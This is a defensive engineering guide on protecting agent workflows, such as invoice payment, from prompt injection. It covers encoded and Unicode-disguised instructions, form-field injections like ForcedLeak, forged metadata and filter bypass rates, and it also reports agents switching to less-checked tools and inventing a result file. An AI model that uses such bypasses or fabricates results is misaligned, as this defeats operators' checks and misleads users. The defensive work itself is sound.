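5. Forbid fallback to a less-checked tool. ToolMaze counts a switch to another tool as good recovery, but its scoring doesn't consider whether the alternative has the same security checks. An agent that moves from a filtered web-fetch tool to a terminal download may bypass the filter entirely. List the approved alternatives for each tool and have a policy check refuse the rest, alongside any wider limits on tool permissions. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, summarises an August report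 by Johann Rehberger of an attack that he claims succeeds 80% of the time against the automatic approval mode in Anthropic's coding agent, though a later note explains that the agent was confused by its environment and did not follow planted instructions.

The security blogger fatherlinux (2026) tested a defence against this kind of fallback in *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)*. Without the defence, an agent running Claude Opus 5 downloaded a harmless test archive in six of eight runs, although it never ran the code inside. When the fetch tool returned a notice forbidding the use of other tools, the agent didn't attempt the download. The blogger built both the test and the product it tested, and eight runs are too few for a reliable rate.

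6. Send each retry through the full chain of checks. Treat it as a new action, with new arguments for the policy check and a new response for the filter. If a person approved one payment, that approval shouldn't cover a retry with a different amount or account. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) recommends safeguards that persist across repeated requests, after its researchers found that one in Microsoft Copilot Personal covered only the first web request, a flaw that Microsoft had patched by January 14, 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*.

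7. Keep block messages from revealing the rule. "Payments above €5,000 need approval" invites an agent to split a payment, even if it is only trying to finish the job. It also helps an attacker who can see the reply to revise the next attempt. Return "ACTION_NOT_ALLOWED. Stop and ask the user." and keep the rule and an incident number in the log. Staff will still need a way to look up the reason, or they will have trouble correcting honest mistakes. An attacker can learn something from repeated refusals even when the wording never changes, which is another reason to cap retries.

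### A web fetch before and after

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's delivery terms, and the supplier's website refuses the request. Without a review, the model might receive this:

> Fetch failed: HTTP 406. Server response: Automated readers are not supported. Please open this page in another program.

The tool's maker wrote the opening words, and the website's owner wrote the server response. The response is probably an honest message for human visitors, but an agent with a terminal could take it as a reason to download the page without the fetch tool's checks.

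After the review, the program recognises the 406 status, logs the original response and returns this:

> PAGE_UNAVAILABLE. Do not request this page again or open it with another tool. Tell the user it could not be read, then continue with the rest of the task.

The new message leaves out the web address, because the agent already has it and the address may contain text written by an outsider. It limits the prohibition to one page, since a capable model might abandon the whole task if the prohibition were broader. A policy check also refuses requests for that page from other tools until the task ends, in case the model ignores the message. The user can still open the page in a browser and supply the terms.

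The fetch tool that fatherlinux built always returns a warning for statuses 406 and 415. For other refusals, such as 403, it runs the server's text through three layers of screening and passes on the error if none flags it. This preserves useful detail, but an outsider's instruction can reach the model if the screening misses it. Returning a fixed code instead avoids that risk but also discards helpful explanations.

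### What less detail costs

Xu and Wu's results show where a shorter error message would matter. The figures are mean recovery rates for the five models. The last column uses the second wording of the correct step, which names the login tool for expired credentials and missing permissions.

| Failure | Generic notice | Cause alone | Cause with correct step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% |
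| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| Missing resource | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Expired credentials | 61% | 82% | 84% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Rate limit reached | 59% | 5% | 88% |

Detail in the error message made little difference when the agent could find the mistake in its own call. But real services can reject a request for less obvious reasons, and an agent may then need to know which field was wrong. An expired login is easy to handle with an error code, because naming the cause was enough to raise recovery from 61% to 82%.

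When agents hit a rate limit, an error message that named the cause but gave no next step worked much worse than "Operation failed." The agents apparently took the limit as a reason to stop. Replacing a full error message with RATE_LIMITED and no guidance could therefore make a workflow less reliable than a message that explains nothing would.

Whether an agent may log in again after a service refuses it permission is a security decision. In the missing-permission test, naming the login tool helped agents recover in 53% of trials, and each recovery counted as a success. If an operator prefers that agents never log in again after a refusal, handing the task to a person is the correct outcome, even though the benchmark would count it as a failure.

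Software repair offers related evidence that suggested fixes are valuable. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) compared versions of 65 complete bug reports with different information removed. Removing the suggested fix reduced the odds of a successful repair by about a third, while removing the steps to reproduce the fault and the expected behaviour had no significant effect. Bug reports are much longer than tool errors, so the size of the effect may differ for tool errors. Still, the result suggests that an operator who deletes an outsider's proposed fix should replace it with a safe one.

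Operator-written guidance can recover some of the lost performance. When Zhu and colleagues added a prompt that prepared agents for tool failures, average success on tasks with a failing tool rose from 21.9% to 42.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 26.4% to 46.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Clear instructions to stop can also help. Woo and colleagues ran a small test in which a data service refused a coding agent access. With such instructions, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without them, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs and invented a result file in 33% with one model, and did each in 50% of runs with the other.

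A cheaper option is to have a model delete next steps from errors and keep the cause. When Xu and Wu did this with a short prompt to GPT-6 Luna, recovery on expired credentials rose from 45% to 82%. The prompt removed the next step from 752 of the 764 surveyed messages that had a separable one, but it left the remaining words unchanged in only 548. The test used messages written in good faith. An attacker could try to influence the model doing the deleting, or plant a false cause that the model would keep. The method is therefore better suited to poorly worded messages from a known tool maker than to text from an outside server.

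An operator can set different rules for different tools. It can keep a tool's detailed error messages if it has reviewed the source code and pinned the version, and if the messages contain no text from outside the tool. A tool that passes on responses from the open web should return only error codes and guidance written by the operator, even if some tasks then need a person to finish them.

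## How should encoded content be checked?

In the invoice workflow, the filter scored a PDF attachment before another program decoded it. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), which examines Base64 among other cases, attributes the risk to this order. An operator can instead decode the attachment first, screen the result and give the workflow only the screened copy. This works for any encoding that a program can reverse without a secret key.

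### What a program can undo without a key

Encoding rewrites data in a different set of characters, and anyone who knows the format can reverse it. Base64, for example, turns every three bytes into four characters. Compression shortens data by describing its repetitions, and reversing it takes no secret either. Encryption scrambles data with a key, so a filter without the key has nothing to read. (Shifting every letter along the alphabet is technically a cipher, but it has only 25 possible settings, and a program can try them all.)

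Look-alike and invisible characters leave text legible to a person but change its code points, the numbers that computers store for characters. A Cyrillic "е" looks like a Latin "e" but has a different code point. A zero-width space takes up no room on the screen, but one in the middle of a word keeps a program from finding that word in a search.

| Form | Example | Can a filter undo it without a key? |
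| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoding | Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding | Yes, exactly, if it knows the format |
| Compression | ZIP, gzip | Yes, exactly, but the output may be far larger than the input |
| Encryption | Password-protected PDF | No |
| Look-alike characters | Cyrillic "е" in an English word | Approximately, with a table of similar characters |
| Invisible characters | Zero-width space | It can delete them, but some languages and emoji need them |

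Filters vary in which kinds of encoded text they can detect without a separate decoding step. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments made by agents, the input scanner recognised instructions written with look-alike letters, zero-width characters or full-width Latin letters. It missed instructions in Base64 or URL encoding, which had to be decoded first. An operator can use harmless test strings to check which encodings its own filter catches.

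### A bounded decoding procedure

1. Decide whether the field should carry encoded content at all. An attachment should, while a supplier's name or an invoice number shouldn't. Write a rule for each field that names the expected formats in order and sets a size limit.

2. Reject unexpected encoded content or set it aside for a person. A program can't recognise Base64 from its characters alone, since the word "blue" is also a valid Base64 string. A practical test looks for long unbroken runs that mix capitals, small letters and digits. It will also catch some tracking numbers and web addresses, so setting the message aside does less harm than deleting it.

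3. Decode with the same library, version and settings as the workflow. Two decoders can read one string differently. Python's standard Base64 function skips characters that don't belong to the format unless the developer asks for strict checking, while other decoders reject the whole string. If the filter's decoder fails and the workflow's decoder succeeds, the text goes through unscreened. The simplest arrangement is to decode once and use that result everywhere.

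4. Limit depth, size and expansion. Depth is the number of layers, so a Base64 string containing a ZIP file has two. Base64 shrinks by a quarter when decoded, but ZIP's usual compression method can reduce very repetitive data about a thousandfold, and a 1 MB file could fill a gigabyte of memory. The decoder should count bytes as it produces them and stop at the limit, because the size stated inside an archive may be false.

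5. Screen the result. Only a clean verdict lets the text continue. A time-out, an error or a "skipped" result counts as a failure.

6. Pass on the checked copy, not the original. If the original continues, a later program will decode it again, perhaps with different settings. The checked copy keeps its source label, since a supplier's note is still a supplier's note after decoding.

In pseudocode, the whole procedure is short:

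```
function prepare(field, value):
    rule = RULES[field]             # decoders in order, and limits
    data = value

    for decode in rule.decoders:    # an empty list for plain text
        data = decode(data, rule.max_bytes, rule.max_ratio)
        if data is ERROR:           # malformed, or over a limit
            return set_aside(value)

    if looks_encoded(data):         # a layer the rule doesn't allow
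        return set_aside(value)

    text = NFC(remove_listed_invisibles(data))
    for version in [text, fold(text)]:
        if screen(version) is not CLEAN:
            return set_aside(value)

    return text                     # the workflow never reads value
```

The list of decoders also sets the depth limit, because the program never decodes more layers than the list contains. (NFC and `fold` are Unicode steps, explained below.)

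*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* proposes a more open-ended design for layered encodings, which its tests did not cover. The program keeps decoding until the text stops changing and rescans it at every level. This can find a layer that nobody predicted, but it may also turn a product code that happens to be valid Base64 into nonsense. The design suits free text better than fields with a known format, and it needs a cap on the number of decoding rounds.

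Adding decoders has diminishing returns. *The Framing Gap* (2026) found that a guard on outgoing text neutralised exactly the encodings its developers had built it to reverse. An operator gains more from refusing encoded content in fields that don't need it, because a program can refuse a string it can't decode.

### A worked example

Suppose the accounts department accepts plain-text attachments under a rule that allows one layer of Base64 and up to 5 MB of output. A staff member sends a test e-mail whose attachment contains the harmless marker phrase "blue heron 4417".

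1. The mail system sends the attachment as `Ymx1ZSBoZXJvbiA0NDE3`. A search for the marker in this string finds nothing.
2. The program looks up the rule, runs the Base64 decoder once and gets 15 bytes, "blue heron 4417".
3. The result contains no long unbroken run, so the program treats it as fully decoded.
4. The filter, which staff have set to flag the marker, now finds it, and the program sets the message aside.
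5. Staff remove the marker from the flag list and send the e-mail again. This time the workflow receives the 15 readable characters and never receives the Base64 string.

Two variations test the limits on decoding. If the sender puts the Base64 string in the invoice-number field, the program should set it aside without decoding it, because the rule for that field has no decoders. If the sender encodes the phrase twice, the first decoding produces another Base64 string, which the program should also set aside.

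### Unicode normalisation

Unicode, the standard that assigns code points, sometimes offers several ways to write the same character. The letter "Å" can be one code point, or a plain "A" followed by a combining ring. Normalisation converts such alternatives to one form, and the standard defines four:

- NFC combines a letter and its marks into one code point where it can.
- NFD splits them apart.
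- NFKC and NFKD do the same two jobs and also replace stylistic variants, such as full-width letters, with ordinary characters.

*Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcription, gives the example of a Gothic-style capital T, which NFC leaves unchanged and NFKC converts to an ordinary T.

No Unicode normalisation form merges a Cyrillic "е" with a Latin "e", because they are different letters. Unicode publishes a separate list of such confusable characters. Its security mechanisms also include mixed-script detection, which can flag a word containing both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a "skeleton" mapping, which converts look-alikes to one shared form. Normalisation doesn't remove zero-width spaces either. Each disguise therefore needs its own step, as the marker phrase shows.

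| Version of the marker | Step that restores "blue heron 4417" |
| --- | --- |
| Base64 | Decoding |
| Full-width letters | NFKC |
| Zero-width space inside "heron" | Removing listed invisible characters |
| Cyrillic "е" in "blue" | Look-alike mapping |
| Encrypted text | None without the key |

These steps can damage legitimate text. *Data interference* (2025), which is about text collections for language research, explains that some writers call NFKC and NFKD "destructive" because they turn a subscript digit into an ordinary one, losing its meaning. Similarly, an invoice price of "€100¹", where the raised 1 points to a footnote, would become "€1001".

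Cleaning does more damage to text in other scripts. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), which studies watermarks made of invisible characters, treats two invisible joining characters as necessary in Arabic and in scripts that fuse consonants into combined shapes. A program that deletes every invisible character would misspell words in Persian, which uses the Arabic script. Removing combining marks turns the Japanese が ("ga") into か ("ka"). Replacing letters with their Latin look-alikes turns the Russian word "сор" (litter) into the English "cop".

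*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) uses nearly all these steps in a detector of AI-written text. It replaces look-alike characters using a table, simplifies quotation marks and dashes, decomposes characters and drops their marks, deletes every invisible format character and collapses spaces. This is reasonable for a copy of English text that only the classifier reads, but it would ruin a Persian supplier's letter if the workflow received the normalised version. Normalising text helped when the classifier was in use, but normalising the training data removed disguises that the classifier could have learned from, which matters to operators that train their own filters.

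The solution is to make two copies, as the pseudocode does. For the workflow's copy, the code only applies NFC and removes a short list of invisible characters. The `fold` function makes a second copy with NFKC and look-alike mapping, and only the filter reads it. The filter scores both copies.

The list of characters to remove should be narrow. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends stripping suspicious zero-width sequences and the Tags block, a range of invisible counterparts to ordinary letters, but advises against filtering broad Unicode categories because that breaks emoji. The flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales also use the Tags block, so a consumer chat service might not want to strip it, though an accounts department can do without those flags.

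### Attachments, images and signed tokens

PDF files usually store their text compressed, so the rule for a PDF needs a Base64 decoder followed by the department's own PDF reader, with the expansion limit applied to both. If a PDF needs a password, the reader returns an error and the program sets the file aside so that a clerk can ask the supplier for an unprotected copy. If the department has to open such files routinely, it should decrypt them inside the same procedure rather than let the agent do it with a password from the e-mail.

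An image can carry text that a text-only filter never receives. In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested text-only filters on harmful requests rendered as pictures, and the filters blocked none of them. When a model transcribed each picture first, the block rate rose to between 67% and 90%, depending on the filter. One filter, WildGuard, blocked 92% of these attacks when it read the raw transcript and 42% when it read a reworded version. A program that prepares images for a filter should therefore copy the words exactly and not summarise them.

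The increase in false alarms depended heavily on the filter. Transcription raised the share of harmless images blocked by 9 percentage points with LlamaGuard-3 and by 69 points with WildGuard. These images came from a difficult benchmark, so the filters may block a smaller share of ordinary invoices. Still, an operator can't assume that a filter chosen for plain text will work well on transcripts.

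In that experiment, the main model still read the original image after the filter had approved the transcript. If a task needs only the words, such as reading a scanned invoice, the workflow can pass on just the transcript. A photograph of damaged goods is harder because the model has to see the picture, but the filter has checked only whatever text could be extracted from it.

Attackers can also switch encodings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of eleven encodings worked. With no defence, 89% to 94% of requests succeeded, and 68% to 70% still did with decoding and the strongest filter. Screening the text both before and after decoding reduced this to between 43% and 69%, but most filters then refused more than four fifths of the harmless test requests. The attacks were requests for forbidden content, not injections, so the rates don't transfer to an invoice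 workflow. The results still show that each additional version a filter scores is another chance of a false alarm, so an operator should measure how many false alarms this adds before screening both versions of everything.

Signed tokens, which programs use to prove who a user is, look encrypted but often aren't. A common kind, the JSON Web Token, normally consists of three Base64 parts joined by dots, and anyone can decode the first two. The signature shows who issued the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are safe for a model to read. A display name, for example, may hold whatever the user typed at registration. Ordinary code should verify the token and pass on only the values the workflow needs. The token itself should stay out of the prompt, since anyone who obtains it may be able to act as the user.

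### How often encoded injections succeed

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*. Each model ran in an agent that could read web pages and search a company knowledge base containing a secret. The agent had to summarise a page with hidden instructions, and an attack succeeded if the secret reached the researchers' server. The researchers wrote 89 instruction texts and tried each in 12 versions, for 1,068 attempts per model. One version was the unmodified text, and others used Base64, binary, zero-width characters, emoji or a Hindi translation. Help Net Security covered the study in *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*.

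Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of attempts. The next most vulnerable model, Mercury, leaked it in 29.1%, and six models had a leak rate of 0.0%. Model size had no clear relation to the leak rate.

Disguising the instructions made them less effective overall. Unmodified text succeeded most often, at just over 12% across all models, closely followed by text prefixed with terminal control codes. Base64 was largely ineffective, and no model appeared able to decode binary. Rall and colleagues suggest that models now detect Base64 reliably, though attacks may also fail because a model decodes the text incorrectly.

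Encoded content could still be harmful despite these results. The agent had no filter in front of it, so the test measured only whether a model would read and obey the text. An attacker who faces a filter may encode an instruction to get it past the filter, even if the model is then less likely to follow it. The researchers also tried each version only once, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

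*Reverse CAPTCHA* tested five models from two providers on invisible instructions and found that tools let the models decode text they would otherwise ignore. Compliance reached 69% to 100% in the most favourable conditions, but only when the prompt also explained how to decode the text. An operator that adds a code tool to an agent should therefore repeat its encoding tests, even if the model hasn't changed.

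### Filters that read too little or too late

A filter has to be fast, so it is usually a smaller model than the one it protects and may fail to decode text that the larger model can. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two small filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on harmful requests in 19 encodings. Neither filter blocked more than 2% of the requests written in ciphers.

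The researchers also examined the filters' internal states for signs of the harmful content. Of 100 harmful requests interleaved with zero-width characters, 8 got through one filter and 7 got through the other despite producing such signs. Decoding the text first helps if a filter couldn't interpret it, but a filter that interpreted the text and still passed it needs better training. For the ciphers, the method couldn't establish which of these failures had occurred.

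No filter that runs materially faster than the model it protects can separate all harmful prompts from harmless ones, according to a theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Feng and colleagues. A filter as capable as the main model avoids that particular limit but makes every prompt slower and more expensive to process, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) notes. For formats that a program can reverse exactly, ordinary decoding code is cheaper and more predictable than a larger filter.

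SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reports that researchers got encrypted instructions past the two chatbots' filters because the text became readable only inside the chatbots' code tools. A filter on the incoming message can stop this only by refusing text it can't read. An operator can also filter the code tool's output before the model reads it. Filtering the output doesn't help if the decrypted content is a program that runs inside the tool, so the tool also needs to run without network access or stored passwords.

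Checks can also finish too late. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the agent Manus ran researchers' harmless test code from an e-mail before it warned the user, a flaw that has since been fixed. In the procedure above, `prepare` returns nothing until the filter has returned its result, so later programs have nothing to run before then. An operator that screens in parallel with the workflow to save time loses this protection. It is also lost if the agent can decode a string and execute the result in one tool call, because no check can run between the two steps.

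### Spotlighting

Operators sometimes encode text themselves. Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking documents as untrusted, can convert them to Base64. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. The results below are for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which obeyed the instruction in roughly 50% to 60% of cases without spotlighting.

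| Version | What the program does to the document | Attack success rate when summarising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiting | Puts a marker before and after it | About half the original rate |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with a marker | 3.1% |
| Encoding | Converts it to Base64 | 0.0% |

In each case, the system prompt also described the marking and told the model not to follow instructions in the document. Base64 worked best against attacks, but GPT-3.5-Turbo became much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to read encoded text. GPT-4 still performed well, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They tested only simple, non-adaptive variations on one instruction, so the low attack success rates are weak evidence of how well spotlighting would work against an attacker who knows the operator uses it.

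Google later tested its Gemini model with a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the variant worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the injected text, which made the model less likely to recognise an instruction. If that holds for other models, the benefit comes more from garbling the attack than from the model understanding that the document is untrusted. According to the same paper, protection is likely to be weaker in some languages.

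According to Microsoft's documentation, spotlighting is a preview feature and works only with models called through the Chat Completions interface. The Base64 text it produces uses more tokens than the original document, so it costs more to process and may exceed the model's input limit. Replies occasionally mention that a document was in Base64, which can confuse users who never asked about it.

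Spotlighting has to come after screening. If the operator encodes a document first, any later filter receives Base64 and may miss an instruction that it would have flagged in plain text. In the accounts department, the program should run `prepare` and then apply the marking to the screened text. A gateway that rejects unexpected Base64 will need an exception for this field, limited to text from the department's own marking program. Without that exception, the gateway will block every spotlighted document, or staff will turn off the rule for all traffic so that they can process invoices.

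Microsoft (2025) presents spotlighting as one layer of defence alongside detection and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. Combining it with other defences is sensible because a model that can decode a document well enough to summarise it can also read any instructions inside.

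## How should structured fields and text assembled from several sources be checked?

After the invoice workflow decodes and screens an attachment, a model copies the supplier's details into a structured record, and ordinary code checks the record against a schema. This keeps outside text out of many fields, because a field that accepts only numbers can't hold a sentence. But the fields for names, subjects and notes still accept free text, and the schema check runs before the prompt builder combines those fields, so it doesn't cover the combined text.

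### Why a valid record can carry an instruction

Besides the fields and their types, a schema can set limits such as a maximum length. Some software applies the schema while a model is writing, by ruling out every next token that would break it. According to a case study published by JSON Schema, the project behind a common schema language, this method makes invalid output impossible. Valid output can still be harmful. Eric (2026), in *輸出端防禦* ("output-side defence"), points out that a schema can check whether a field is present, has the right type and is short enough, but a valid string may contain markup that a browser would act on.

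The same is true of ordinary language. "Please pay this invoice today" is a valid value for the supplier's note, and many honest suppliers write something similar. An operator can't reject every note that contains a request, so it has to limit what a note can affect.

Schemas also often enforce less than their authors expect. JSON Schema accepts fields the schema doesn't mention unless the author sets `additionalProperties` to false. Its patterns match anywhere in a string, so `INV-[0-9]{4}` accepts a paragraph that contains "INV-0388". Adding `^` at the start and `$` at the end restricts the field to the number alone. Many validators ignore the `format` keyword by default, so a field marked as a date may accept any text. A reviewer can find these gaps quickly by putting a harmless sentence in every field of a test record and noting which fields accept it.

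### Form fields that steered enterprise assistants

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature copies what visitors type into a website form straight into a company's customer database. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Noma reported in July 2025 that an entry in such a form could make an agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform leak customer data, a flaw rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The entry went in the form's description field, which accepted up to 42,000 characters (ThaiCERT, *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, 2025), far more than a sales enquiry usually needs.

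Salesforce responded with patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to a company statement quoted by the news site Salesforce Ben. Noma also advised customers to apply strict validation and injection detection to every field that outsiders can fill in. In September 2026, researchers at Zenity Labs disclosed that they had again steered Agentforce through Web-to-Lead forms and got data past its trusted-address control (Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). Salesforce had fixed the bypass on August 18. Both published fixes restrict where an agent's output can go, so the customer still has to decide what the form may contain and what an agent that reads it may do.

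A similar flaw affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. The official entry for CVE-2026-21520, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), gives the flaw a score of 7.5 and says only that it let an unauthenticated attacker view sensitive information. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports Capsule Security's finding that text in a SharePoint form could override an agent's instructions and send data to an outsider. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* says defence controls detected the leak but didn't block it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation as of January 24, 2026.

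### Rules for each type of field

The narrower a field's type, the less an outsider can put in it. Payment terms, for example, don't need a free-text field if the department only agrees to 14, 30 or 60 days.

| Field type | What to enforce | What remains possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed choice | Exact match with a list kept in code; no automatic correction of near misses | A permitted but false choice, such as "urgent" |
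| Number | Numeric type, range, decimal places and unit; comparison with related figures | A wrong number inside the range |
| Identifier | Anchored pattern, short maximum length, check digits where they exist, and a lookup in the register | A genuine identifier that belongs to another record |
| Link | Approved hosts, compared exactly after parsing; no automatic opening | Harmful content on an approved site, or an approved domain that has changed hands |
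| Free text | Plain text, a realistic maximum length, and a filter | A false claim or a persuasive request in ordinary words |

Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that Agentforce's list of approved addresses included an expired domain that an attacker could acquire. Operators should therefore review their own lists on a schedule and remove any domain whose owner they can't confirm.

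A rule for invoice numbers that allows letters and hyphens will accept "PAY-TODAY". Requiring digits after a fixed prefix prevents this. Check digits, such as those in international bank account numbers, catch typing errors but don't show who owns the account.

The free-text rule should apply to display names, file names, subject lines and job titles, however short they are, because people can type anything into them.

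The table below shows possible rules for the supplier record. The last column matters most because text that never enters the payment prompt can't influence the payment model.

| Field | Rule | What the payment model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Code matches the sender's verified address with the register | The name in the register |
| Invoice number | Fixed prefix and 4 to 10 digits; not already paid | The number |
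| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD | The code |
| Amount | Positive, two decimal places, no more than the open order | The number |
| Account number | Pattern and check digits; identical to the registered account | Nothing |
| Payment terms | 14, 30 or 60 days; identical to the contract | The number of days |
| Link to the invoice | The supplier's registered host only | Nothing |
| E-mail subject | Up to 150 characters, screened | Nothing |
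| Note | Up to 500 characters, screened | Nothing |

The payment program can take the account number directly from the register. This is consistent with broader rules on where an action's values may come from. The clerk still sees the subject and note next to the proposed payment.

If a supplier writes "this replaces invoice 0387" in a note that the agent never sees, the agent may pay both invoices. To catch such cases, the department can have a separate model, with no tools, sort each note into one of four categories: no action needed, replacement invoice, changed details, or other. Notes in the last three categories go to a clerk. A supplier could still word a note so that the model picks the wrong category, but at worst the payment then proceeds under the ordinary rules without a clerk's extra review.

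A filter alone is weak protection if an agent must act on free text. In tests, Microsoft 365 Copilot rejected a direct instruction in an e-mail but followed the same request when researchers presented it as a routine business requirement (TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026)). Microsoft's own injection protections did not prevent these attacks, and the company patched the last of three related flaws on November 15, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

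### Forged metadata

Outside text can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. When an agent lists a mailbox, its model receives each e-mail's sender, subject and body as one stretch of text. The mail service wrote the sender field, while an outsider wrote the body. If part of the body resembles the entry for another e-mail, the model may count two e-mails and attribute one to somebody who never wrote it. A conventional parser wouldn't make this mistake, because it follows exact rules about where each field ends.

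Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an agent reads into trusted data, which a tool or the agent program generates, and untrusted data, which outsiders can write. In an ordinary injection, the model mistakes untrusted data for an instruction, whereas in what they call agent data injection, it mistakes untrusted data for trusted data and carries on with the user's task using false information.

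The researchers demonstrated the problem in six products.

| Forged item | Result | Affected agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Element number on a web page | The agent clicked a different button from the one it intended | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
| Author and role on a comment | The agent ran an outsider's command as if a project maintainer had written it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |
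| Record of an earlier tool call | The agent accepted a code change without reading it | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI |

Asking the user for approval didn't reliably help. The coding agents requested approval, but the reasons they displayed repeated their misreading, so a user would probably agree. Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked but didn't name the element. An approval message is more useful if code builds it from the original record, with the comment's real author or the button's real label. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all the vendors, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged them.

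#### Why random identifiers stopped one attack

A web agent usually reads a page as a list of elements, such as buttons and paragraphs, each with an identifier assigned by a program. The model replies with the identifier of the element to click, and the program finds that element on the real page. The three affected agents numbered elements in order, so someone who posted a product review could predict a button's number.

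ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, assigned random identifiers while the agent was running. A reviewer who had posted text earlier couldn't know which identifier the button would get, and the attack failed.

The researchers measured this defence on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in late 2025 or earlier. Forged page elements misled the models in 33.3% to 100% of attempts when the numbers were predictable and in none when the identifiers were random. When the forged text contained the correct random identifier, the rate rose again to 60% to 100%. The protection lasts only as long as outsiders can't guess or see the identifiers, because the models hadn't become better at recognising forgeries. An operator should generate new identifiers each time the agent reads a page. The tests used six characters, which gives about 2.2 billion combinations if they are lower-case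 letters and digits.

A similar method works for JSON records. The program adds a random ending to every field name, so that "sender" might become "sender_f7x9k2", and the system prompt tells the model to trust only fields with that ending. This cut the success rate of forged fields from 31.3–43.3% to at most 3.0%.

Escaping, the traditional remedy, did much less. It marks a quotation mark or bracket as ordinary text so that a parser won't treat it as the end of a field. Models often treated the escaped characters as real boundaries anyway, and even unrelated symbols used in their place had a similar effect. Removing all such characters from outside text cut the attack success rate on JSON to 3.0% or less, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 81.2%–84.8% to 67.9%–72.3%, because web addresses and file paths need some of the same characters.

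#### What happened in complete agents

Choi and colleagues also ran 108 data injections against complete agents in simulated e-mail, banking, travel and chat tasks. All the agents used GPT-5.2. In the table below, Progent enforces rules on tool calls, and CaMeL keeps outside values in labelled variables and restricts where those values can go.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
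| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary instruction injections succeeded in only 0.2% of attempts against the same agent with no added defence. The model had learned to resist commands from outsiders but not false data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available injection filter, flagged 326 of 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 data injections. A monitor that compared the agent's actions with the user's request let 94 of the 108 data injections through, since the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

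These figures apply to an attacker who knows how the agent lays out its data. That is realistic for open-source tools and programs that anyone can run locally, but less so for a private workflow. Newer models may also do better, so operators should repeat the test on their own systems.

The random field names failed mostly when an attacker added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in an account history. The agent included the item in its total even though the field names had the wrong ending. In such cases, it is better for ordinary code to count and add up the records, then give the model the result.

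The same principle covers most uses of metadata. If a user wants only the maintainer's advice, code can select the maintainer's comments by account before the model reads any of them. In accounts, code looks up the supplier from the mail server's record, so the model doesn't have to work out who sent an invoice. Even a genuine sender field doesn't prove that the supplier wrote the message, since somebody may have taken over the supplier's mailbox.

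### Carrying source labels through a join

Code can apply such rules only if it still has a record of who wrote each piece of text. For the supplier's note, a source label in a separate database column would preserve that information. The label needs at least the origin (such as the e-mail's identifier), the author and a trust level.

The source label should be kept outside the text. A line in the prompt such as "from the finance department" may help the model, but no check should depend on it, because an outsider can write the same line.

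The accounts department could use three trust levels:

- **Operator text** covers instructions that the department wrote and keeps in its code.
- **Checked data** covers values that code has matched with the register or a contract.
- **Outside text** covers everything that a supplier or another outsider may have written or influenced.

When a join step combines several pieces, the result gets the lowest level among them:

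```
trust(joined) = min(trust(part) for part in parts)
```

A prompt that contains the department's instructions, a registered supplier's name and the supplier's note therefore counts as outside text. The model should still follow the department's instructions. The label matters afterwards, because any payment or summary that results from the prompt may reflect what the supplier wrote.

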